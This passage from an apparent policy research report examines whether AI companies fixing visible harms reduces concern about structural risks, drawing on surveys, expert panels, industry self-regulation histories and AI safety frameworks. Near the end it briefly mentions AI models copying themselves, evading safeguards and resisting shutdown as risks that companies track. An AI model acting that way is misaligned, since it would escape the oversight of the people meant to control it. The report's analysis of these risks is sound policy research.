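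The third experiment was larger and did not replicate the result. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which is consistent with a fall of up to 0.2 points but hardly with one of 0.42. It had no British participants, though, so it cannot rule out a fall among them. Overall, the experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care much less about bias or misinformation. People in the third experiment also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

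The results are less informative about crowding out, because participants read about risks, whereas crowding out starts with news that a company has reduced one. Hoes and Gilardi also did not measure concern about structural risks such as gradual disempowerment. Job losses, which they count as an immediate harm, could contribute to people losing economic influence, but someone can fear unemployment without having thought about how it would affect the state.

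The crowding-out claim is that a nearer problem displaces a more distant one, so a more relevant question is whether the headlines about immediate risks lowered concern about existential ones. The design allows this comparison, and the article plots the average ratings of all four groups in the third experiment. However, its text gives no estimate of this effect, and its conclusion covers only the effect of existential-risk headlines on concern about immediate risks. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so other researchers could calculate the missing estimate.

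The two effects may differ. News stories often cover chatbots spreading false information, so someone reading about extinction will easily remember that problem too, but a person reading about false information may never think of extinction.

Ratings also don't show how people divide limited attention, since a participant can rate every risk 9 out of 10, while a committee with limited time has to choose which risks to discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, therefore treats the findings as evidence against a simple kind of distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

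### Worries that grow together

Some people argue that more concern about one AI risk usually increases concern about others. Brauner and Chan (2023) made a milder claim in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, arguing that doomsday risks were no reason to stop talking about present harms. The stronger claim is also plausible, because a person who learns that companies cannot fully control their models has a new reason to doubt what those companies say about privacy.

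In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, headlines about extinction also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. The increase was smaller in the third experiment and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, responded to the paper by publicly admitting he had been wrong. He thought distraction had occurred neither in individual opinion nor among the groups that lobby for policy. His example was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which combined safety and security standards with protections for citizens and workers. Campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophic risks had both gained from it, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

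Funding for work on present harms did not obviously collapse either. In August 2023, after a spring full of warnings about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies announced plans to spend more than $200 million on present harms. These sums are evidence against a collapse in funding but not much evidence for or against a smaller loss, because they might have been larger if extinction had stayed out of the news.

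People who specialise in AI risk also seem able to think about several kinds at once. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a text analysis of LessWrong, the forum where Dai posted the argument about legible problems, found that discussion moved towards tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT and again, less strongly, after GPT-4. Most individual contributors kept writing about the full range of risks, but the shift left other risks with a smaller share of the forum's discussion.

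General attention to AI may help many causes at once. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT, and 504 in spring 2023, after it. Support for regulating AI rose significantly, reaching a majority among Republicans. The officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and they favoured policies on varied subjects, including data privacy and AI-related unemployment. The only proposal they strongly opposed was a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, although most of them expected AI to hurt jobs and worsen inequality.

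The complements argument is compatible with crowding out. A scandal can raise concern about a structural risk, and fixing the harm can then reverse part of that increase, as with the hearings in the imaginary legislature. But a fix may lower concern about other risks less readily than a scandal raises it, since the pension nudge in the carbon tax experiments did not change support for the tax.

People can worry about several AI risks at once, but a remedy for one risk can make another worse. For example, a government that licenses only a few trusted companies to build powerful AI may reduce misuse but also increase those companies' power. Someone worried about both risks would then have to choose which one to prioritize.

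### Fearful and hopeful news

Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, comes closer to testing the effect of good news. Johanna divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about catastrophic risks from AI. One article focused on the dangers, another highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

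The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Compared with the control group, readers of all three articles were more supportive of a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences among the three were not statistically significant. Readers of the hopeful article tended to think regulation would be more effective, which may explain why they supported it despite seeing less risk than readers of the fearful article.

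News of progress therefore does not have to weaken support for rules, at least when the same article explains that the danger remains. However, the fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most, and people who felt more hopeful tended to support the pause less. This resembles the experiments on voluntary programmes, in which people lost interest in stricter rules after companies had made some progress.

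The evidence is thin. The dissertation used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the texts could explain the differences, and its author warns that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The articles also described efforts against catastrophic risks in general, whereas a company announcing a repair describes one fault.

### What experts and the public put first

Experts and the public prioritise different risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to keep the public engaged. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, the ones about jobs and children mobilised people most and the ones about existential risk least. The researchers work for groups that campaign on AI, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. Their findings are fairly encouraging for anyone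 worried about gradual disempowerment, which would largely begin with jobs, but less so for anyone worried about hidden loyalties in military AI.

The largest recent source on experts' views is a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions in several rounds and sees the group's anonymous answers in between. Between September and November 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy.

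They did this for two scenarios. In one, organisations and governments added no new measures against AI risks. In the other, they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |

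Five risks stayed above 10% with pragmatic measures: power centralization, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). One panellist called power centralization perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues conclude that safeguards inside a model cannot resolve such dynamics, which require competition policy and labour protections.

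That conclusion is reasonable, but the numbers alone do not show a clear split between technical risks that people can fix and structural risks that they cannot. Dangerous capabilities and weapons remained slightly more worrying than power centralization even after the measures. Competitive dynamics, the pressure on companies and states to release AI before it is safe, is as structural as any risk on the list, yet the experts expected it to fall by the largest proportion.

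The two scenarios also gave experts little detail. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic measures short, and acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies. If one expert pictured better chatbot filters and another pictured the break-up of large companies, they were answering different questions about power. We therefore can't use the 11% to estimate how much of the risk would remain after AI products were fixed.

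Such ratings summarise what specialists believe. Saeri and colleagues say they are not calibrated frequencies, and note that in earlier research specialists often gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may also worry more about those risks than their colleagues do. The 10% line is only a reference point, and the uncertainty around the estimates is much wider than one percentage point. For power centralization with no new measures, for example, the 95% interval ran from 12% to 25%.

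This method is poorly suited to slow risks. A forecast that ends in 2030 leaves out most of a process that could take decades, and a million deaths are easier to imagine from a weapon than from a gradual shift in who holds power. The study's definition of power centralization also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so it is broader than the danger of a few people taking control.

The study provides good evidence that experts have not forgotten about power centralization. When they were asked which three risks worried them most, 23.5% of them chose it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If legislatures neglect concentration of power, it is probably not because specialists think it is unimportant. But seeing a list of 24 risks can remind people of risks they might not have mentioned themselves, and nobody compared the experts' views before and after companies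 fixed salient harms.

A smaller European panel ranked the issue even higher. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, questioned 29 policymakers, researchers, campaigners and industry experts over two rounds in mid-2024. In the first round, panellists chose up to three of the most prominent risks to democratic societies from a list. Twelve of 22 (55%) chose the concentration of power in AI companies, ten chose disinformation and nine chose bias. With so few panellists, a few different votes could easily have changed this order. Only two of the 22 worked in industry.

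This study used a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method designed to identify disagreements about policy as well as agreement. When panellists ranked priorities for governing AI, they put the transparency, fairness and trustworthiness of AI systems ahead of testing the safety of advanced models, regulating computing power and enforcing competition law. Concentration of power was their most common worry, but they gave the highest priority to qualities that companies can improve one product at a time.

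The panellists' answers suggest an explanation other than crowding out, although crowding out might also look like this to the people involved. They tended to think the policies they most wanted were unlikely. For example, 86% wanted strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought them likely. People who expect to lose on the larger question may sensibly put their effort into the smaller one. Most panellists had not concluded that companies could police themselves, since 80% disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation.

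### Whether the public trusts companies to govern themselves

A repair can crowd out concern in the way critics fear only if people take it as a sign that the present arrangement works. American polls from 2026 suggest that most people do not think it does. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens, found that 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. Among Republicans, 53% said it had done too little, as did 77% of Democrats.

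Trust in companies is also low. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. The drop suggests that announced fixes don't always raise trust, although new scandals could have cancelled out any gains. The question also covers all businesses that use AI, so it doesn't separate trust in companies that build the models from trust in, say, a shop that uses AI to answer customers.

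People can oppose letting AI companies govern themselves and still doubt that the government would do better. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 59% of them distrusted companies to handle AI responsibly, and 67% distrusted the government to regulate it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) adds that doubts about the government have become more common among Democrats than among Republicans. Democrats therefore want regulation more than Republicans do but have less faith that the current government can provide it. Some of these people might settle for company safeguards, even without trusting companies, because they expect nothing better.

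In Verasight's June 2026 poll, 49% of respondents thought the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, while 16% preferred the companies. In the same poll, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% wanted the government to be able to block a risky one. Verasight asked these questions during a dispute between Anthropic and the government over the safety of a new model, which may have affected the answers.

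In the same poll, 35% of respondents were unsure who should have the final say, and 56% did not feel familiar enough with the situation to say whether they trusted Anthropic or the government more to judge the model's safety. News of a repair might sway these groups more easily than people with firm views.

High support for regulation is also weak evidence of concern about structural risks. Most proposals in these polls deal with testing models, publishing the results or stopping a release. Someone can support all of them because chatbots have given dangerous advice, without ever having considered what happens to a democracy that no longer needs its citizens' taxes. Fixing the chatbots could make that person less interested in the subject before they considered the larger question, and the usual poll questions would not detect this.

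The Annenberg survey gives a rough idea of how much reassurance might reduce support for regulating AI. Among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate it. Among the small group who expected the impact to be very positive, 43% still said so, while 53% thought the current level of regulation was about right. The two groups may differ in many other ways, including their general views on regulation, so reassuring pessimists would not necessarily produce the same 40-point drop.

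## Records of self-regulation in other industries

Several older industries fixed harms voluntarily while governments were considering binding rules, and researchers have since measured some of the results. These cases can help show whether a fix changed what governments did, which opinion surveys can't show.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation, because most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

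As King and Lenox (2000) describe in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the code listed over 100 management practices but required no particular results. For example, a company had to work on reducing waste, but it decided how much to reduce, and using less office paper could have counted. Companies assessed their own progress with no required outside review, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

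King and Lenox followed 3,606 US chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. Members owned about a third of them. The study took the emissions that facilities had to report by law and weighted them by toxicity. It then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and tracked whether each one was getting cleaner or dirtier by comparison.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The slower improvement is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could have missed a real effect. King and Lenox found no sign that the code sped up improvement, but toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly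 half over the decade, so the industry could still point to real progress.

Later studies looked at pollution and accidents separately. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69%, or by about three a year for every 100 plants.

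So members seem to have reduced accidents, the salient harm, and neglected routine emissions, the diffuse one. The sizes of both effects are uncertain. A second method gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, and an earlier version of the pollution study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found higher pollution among members in only some of its tests. Both studies measured what companies did rather than what the public or Congress paid attention to.

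There is some evidence that the code reassured people. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the industry began to regulate itself. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect its members by working on public perception instead of the underlying problem.

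This reassurance probably didn't prevent any laws. In 1990, a year after the code began, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require chemical plants to plan for accidents and to match the best pollution controls already in use at similar plants. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) discusses the accident rule together with Responsible Care, which also makes managers assess risks and write emergency plans.

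Responsible Care is a useful check on the survey experiments because it covered most of the chemical industry's output but required little of companies. In simulations that Malhotra (2019) describes, supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, but in only 16% when all of them took shallow action. Congress still passed the amendments, perhaps because work on them had started before the industry adopted its code.

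### Fewer inspections for volunteers

Voluntary action can also affect how strictly officials enforce existing laws. An example is 33/50, a voluntary programme that the Environmental Protection Agency started in 1991 for the 17 toxic chemicals that Maxwell and colleagues studied. It asked companies to cut their releases from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The agency invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined. They faced no penalty for missing the targets, and the agency said that joining would bring no relief from normal enforcement.

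In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) compared participants in a voluntary pollution-reduction programme with non-participants, using a sample of 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995. They estimated that by 1995, joining had made a facility 26% less likely to be inspected in a given year and 44% less likely to face enforcement action. Using a second model, based on the number of inspections, they estimated a 37% reduction. These estimates exclude any further drop in inspections caused by lower pollution. Companies that had faced more inspections before the programme were also more likely to join.

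The inspections were under the Clean Air Act, which covers many more pollutants than the 17 on the list, so credit for progress on a few chemicals probably reduced scrutiny of others. Critics fear that patching a chatbot will similarly reduce scrutiny of an AI company's other conduct.

The agency may still have made a good bargain. Innes and Sam estimate that joining cut participants' releases by over 45% of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. Inspectors could also spend the time they saved on other companies. However, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe substantial disagreement about whether programmes like this reduce pollution at all. If the sceptics are right, companies got lighter enforcement in return for cuts they would have made anyway.

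The US workplace safety agency has a similar arrangement. According to Toffel and Short, it exempts companies from routine inspections if they keep injury rates low and run a comprehensive safety programme.

### A climate pledge in place of a tax

The clearest record of companies making a promise in exchange for not being regulated comes from Germany. In late 1994, shortly before a United Nations climate conference in Berlin, the government threatened industry with a carbon and energy tax and an ordinance on the use of waste heat. The following March, 15 industry associations pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by "up to" 20% from 1987 levels by 2005. Nearly all of them meant emissions per unit of output, so total emissions could still rise if production grew.

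The declaration was only morally binding. According to the European Environment Agency's case study *Germany*, companies joined mainly to keep the tax and the ordinance from coming into force, and the government held back both. Eight months later, the German industry federation and its Japanese counterpart, Keidanren (1995), jointly argued against an energy tax and for voluntary agreements.

The pledge required little. People involved told the European Environment Agency that associations had often chosen targets because they were easy to reach. Kübler (1998), in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, calculated that industry had met most of its 2005 commitments by 1994 and 1995. Some of the reductions came from the closure and modernisation of East German factories after reunification.

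Public criticism led to a revised declaration in 1996, with yearly reports and an independent institute to verify them. But Böhringer and Frondel (2002), in *Assessing Voluntary Commitments*, found no significant change from earlier trends in the cement industry, the only one with enough data to test. They argue that companies like such pledges because outsiders can't easily tell a real effort from business as usual, and because a pledge may delay or prevent a costly rule.

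When industry extended its pledge in 2000, the government openly agreed to postpone regulatory measures in return, according to the International Energy Agency's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts*. Böhringer and Rutherford report that campaigns for voluntary agreements led several wealthy countries to suspend plans for carbon dioxide taxes. A bargain like this can forestall regulation even if no one believes that industry has solved the problem.

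The tax might have failed in 1995 even without the pledge, though. Governments had discussed a carbon and energy tax for about ten years without agreeing on one. If so, the pledge was a result of the deadlock, as in Lyon's model of weak voluntary agreements.

Germany introduced an energy tax in April 1999, after a change of government, but manufacturers paid only 20% of the agreed rates, as Down To Earth's *Taxing reforms* reports. ZEW's *The Resumption of the Ecological Tax Reform* explains that energy-intensive companies also received compensation, which left many of them with no tax incentive to save energy. Governments often give such discounts to protect exporters. But the 2000 agreement also promised to take industry's contribution into account in the tax, so although the pledge no longer prevented a tax, it may have helped keep industry's rates low.

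### Social media moderation

Social media companies got better at removing harmful posts while governments considered much wider rules on their market power and the design of their products. In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission to review reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. Campaign groups and public bodies tested them by reporting posts, and found that the companies removed 28% in the first round in 2016 and 72% in the round published in early 2019. By then the large platforms were also regularly publishing how many posts they removed.

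These improvements did not prevent wider regulation in Europe. The European Commission proposed two laws in December 2020, and the European Union adopted both in 2022. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative interface designs and requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their recommendation systems. The Digital Markets Act restricts how dominant companies can use their power over competitors.

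In the United States, a major competition bill never reached a vote in the full Senate in 2022. In 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, which dealt with product design, 91 to 3, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended. The companies had improved their moderation and published their reports in both Europe and the United States, so those repairs do not explain why only Europe passed broad laws. Lobbying and the many ways to block a bill in Congress are more likely explanations. Better moderation could still have delayed the European laws, since nobody knows when they would have passed if the companies had kept ignoring reports.

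An earlier German law followed a promise that only some companies kept. In 2015 Facebook, Google and Twitter promised the German government that they would deal with most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. A test in early 2017 found that YouTube, which Google owns, deleted 90% of the criminal posts users reported, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. That summer parliament passed a law with fines of up to €50 million, which applied to YouTube too. This fits the survey finding that voluntary action barely reduces support for rules when only some of an industry takes part.

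### Substitutes and the ozone treaty

For decades, refrigerators and spray cans contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. A technical solution made binding rules on CFCs easier to pass. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, recounts that large chemical companies first opposed an international agreement and later supported it, which helped the 1987 Montreal Protocol succeed.

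DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, identified HFC-134a as a substitute in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. But a substitute that cost more than CFCs would sell poorly while CFCs remained legal. Greenpeace says in *Du Pont* that the company suspended its research on alternatives after Ronald Reagan became president, because it no longer expected political pressure. Greenpeace campaigned against DuPont, but its account fits the company's incentives.

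Those incentives changed in the mid-1980s. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international rules offered DuPont a more profitable market for new chemicals. They also treat the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of US rules as important factors. In March 1988, months after countries signed the Protocol, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. It later told Congress that it had made this promise more than two years before governments agreed to a full phase-out. The promise fits Denicolò's model, in which voluntary action signals that a strict rule is affordable.

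The same treaty covers methyl bromide, a pesticide used on strawberries and tomatoes. Farmers had no equally good replacement, and governments allowed exemptions for years after the main deadline. This suggests that cheap substitutes were an important reason for the rapid progress on CFCs.

The substitutes were a partial fix, because HFC-134a is a powerful greenhouse gas. Governments did not agree to phase down HFCs until 2016, when they amended the Montreal Protocol. That treaty was made to protect the ozone layer, but it had given governments regular meetings, experts and a fund that they could also use to limit global warming.

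### What separates the cases

DuPont could expect to profit from a binding rule, while German manufacturers could expect only higher energy costs. A leading AI company would likewise expect only to lose from a proposed law to limit its size or tax its profits.

It also matters whether governments give up the threat of a rule in return for a promise. Germany postponed its tax in exchange for the declaration, whereas governments had already signed the ozone treaty when DuPont made its promise. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that effective voluntary programmes tend to be backed by pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, and to have impartial checks on compliance. King and Lenox give the example of American nuclear power, where the industry's own safety body twice sent its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which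 shut down a plant in one case. These features help explain whether companies reduce a harm, but a programme that works well could make a law seem less necessary.

The order of events can't show whether self-regulation brings on laws or prevents them. Congress passed new rules a year after the chemical industry adopted its code, while Germany had no energy tax for four years after its industry made a pledge. In both cases, people had already been arguing over the rule for years when companies acted.

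Comparing industries with and without voluntary codes is also misleading, because companies tend to volunteer when they are under pressure. Suppose one industry faces an 80% chance of a strict new law, and adopting a code lowers this to 60%. Another industry has attracted little criticism, has no code and faces a 10% chance. Industries with codes would get strict new laws far more often, even though the code made a law less likely. Innes and Sam corrected for this when they compared companies inside and outside the 33/50 programme, but they measured the enforcement of an existing law. Nobody has made an equally careful comparison for new laws.

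## What AI companies tell the public and governments about risk

Researchers could check the chemical industry's code against the emissions that plants had to report by law. AI companies have fewer legal duties to report, so outsiders depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish, including research papers, safety frameworks, policy submissions and replies to critics. These documents show which risks a company accepts responsibility for and whether it uses its fixes to argue against regulation, but not whether it convinced the public or officials.

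### What company researchers study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, which came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues used an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight subjects. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper.

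Companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Their interest in bias faded, and universities now do most of the research on it. This fits poorly with Powles and Nissenbaum's charge that work on bias is a diversion, although a company could use alignment research as one too.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks that appear once people use a product, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "addictive". Papers containing these words made up 4% of the companies' generative AI research, or 67 papers after the adjustment for authorship. Only six covered behavioural topics such as persuasion and flattery, and none covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

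Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. A company has detailed records of how people use its chatbot, but publishing a study of those records could help someone sue the company. Universities have no chatbots to protect, yet only 6% of their papers covered the same topics, perhaps partly because they rarely have access to company records. Companies also devoted 16% of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities.

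The study provides little evidence about diffuse structural risks because its search terms did not include concentration of power, unemployment or taxes. It also left out Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models to describe how they tested them.

Even when a company publishes test results, outsiders may be unable to judge them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to new indicators and companies added to the index. Developers tended to publish results on their models' capabilities and risks, but disclosed much less about their methods or whether the test questions had appeared in the training data. A reader who learns that a model refuses nearly all dangerous requests may therefore not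 know how difficult the requests were.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades companies on what they do as well as what they disclose. For the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

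The companies did better on current harms, where the best grade was a B-, than on existential safety, where it was a D+. On the institute's number scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0, the nine companies average about 1.3 for current harms and 0.4 for existential safety. This is what one would expect if companies mostly fix what people can see. But four of the nine got a D- or an F for current harms, so those companies had neglected both.

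The existential safety grades are also a poor measure of attention to gradual disempowerment. The experts' comments mostly concern methods for detecting and controlling misaligned AI, and a company could do very well on those without considering structural questions such as who pays taxes. The graders have strong views. One of them, David Krueger, later signed a public statement calling Anthropic unsafe, as did the institute's chair and its president.

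### Which risks have a threshold

A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The most demanding part is the threshold, a level of capability at which the company has promised to act, because a company can publish a test score without promising anything.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat. OpenAI promises to have strong safeguards before releasing such a model. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

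Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. These levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the April 2026 edition. In the same update, Google DeepMind (2025) added another type of capability level in some areas. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that can automate AI research.

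System cards cover more than the frameworks do. The 2025 cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 include refusal rates and scores on a test of social bias. A bad score would embarrass either company, but neither has named a score that would stop a release.

| Risk | What companies measure | Threshold for action |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | What a model could help someone do | Yes |
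| Cyberattacks | How well a model finds and exploits weaknesses | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | How much research work a model can do | Yes |
| Manipulation of beliefs | Persuasion tests, some with human participants | At Google DeepMind, but not at OpenAI |
| Social bias and unsafe answers | Bias scores and refusal rates | No |
| Effects on jobs | Which work tasks people use AI for | No |
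| Concentration of power | No measure of the risk as a whole | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | No measure of the risk as a whole | No |

Most of the risks with thresholds would lead to a sudden event, such as an attack, but the thresholds do not separate salient harms from diffuse ones exactly. Bias is salient but has no threshold. AI that speeds up its own development has one, although its harm could be diffuse, such as a shift in power between companies and countries.

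OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the resulting harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set this high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, an argument based on limited attention.

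Gradual disempowerment might pass most of these tests. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible path to it, and the economic damage could be enormous. The harm would not be immediate, but people might be unable to reverse it. The obstacle is measurement, because evaluating one model cannot show how much a government still depends on its citizens.

Companies can sometimes find a way to measure something that is hard to quantify. One of OpenAI's signs that AI self-improvement has reached the Critical level is that AI makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. OpenAI could respond to that sign by stopping its own research. But if a similar measure showed that taxes on wages were providing a shrinking share of a country's revenue, OpenAI would not know which model to withhold, and withholding one might only send customers to a competitor.

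Frameworks also resemble one another because companies copy from each other. OpenAI says that its five criteria were partly inspired by Meta's framework and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Copying can spread good practice quickly, but it can also spread criteria that slow harms are unlikely to meet.

AI companies' narrow focus on risk comes partly from the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes among severe harms a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, figures that follow California's law on advanced AI. They fit an attack on a power station much better than a ten-year fall in wages, so a company can comply with that part of the law without considering structural risks.

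### Two risks that companies set aside

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper on preventing severe harm from AI that matches or exceeds skilled people. The paper divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. It excludes structural risks from its scope because each one may need its own approach, and because many require new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot create alone.

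This reason is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of structural risk. It is also an admission that a company's technical safety work cannot cover everything. A legislator who reads it has less cause to think good safety research makes laws unnecessary. However, far more people see a company's announcements about safer products than read a passage on scope in a technical paper.

OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to drop persuasion as a category in its Preparedness Framework is harder to classify. The earlier version tracked how persuasive models were, and recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI described the update in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political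 campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding important risks, but said other companies deserved some of the same criticisms. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided. Some praised the framework's clearer categories and greater emphasis on models that copy themselves or evade safeguards.

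OpenAI has a reasonable argument for switching to monitoring persuasion after release. A laboratory test can show whether a model changes one person's mind, but an influence campaign depends on how many people it reaches and who pays for it. The drawback is that no level of persuasiveness will by itself delay a release.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction five months later, which shows that companies do not always drop risks that are hard to measure. It added harmful manipulation to its framework, and a representative said the company had developed new tests involving human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

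In May 2026, OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it meets new rules in California and the European Union. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed manipulation from its voluntary framework, and the new rules seem to have led the company to cover it again, though in a weaker form. The new framework has no capability tiers for manipulation, which OpenAI calls an "exploratory" area.

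Google DeepMind lists manipulation under misuse, and most of OpenAI's examples are deliberate campaigns, such as election interference. Neither category fits the cultural change that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which AI systems spread harmful ideas among themselves without anyone planning it.

### Company work on diffuse risks

Companies have also done work that one would not expect from the crowding-out claim. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its AI model, Claude, that directly addresses concentration of power. It instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

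The reasoning is similar to that of Kulveit and colleagues. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse, and an AI workforce would remove that check unless the AI could refuse too. Anthropic is therefore trying to turn one part of a structural risk into a behavior that a developer can train and test. But a refusal by Claude would not stop someone with access to a different model. The constitution is also mainly about illegitimate power, so it gives Claude no reason to refuse to help a company become dominant by lawfully selling a better product.

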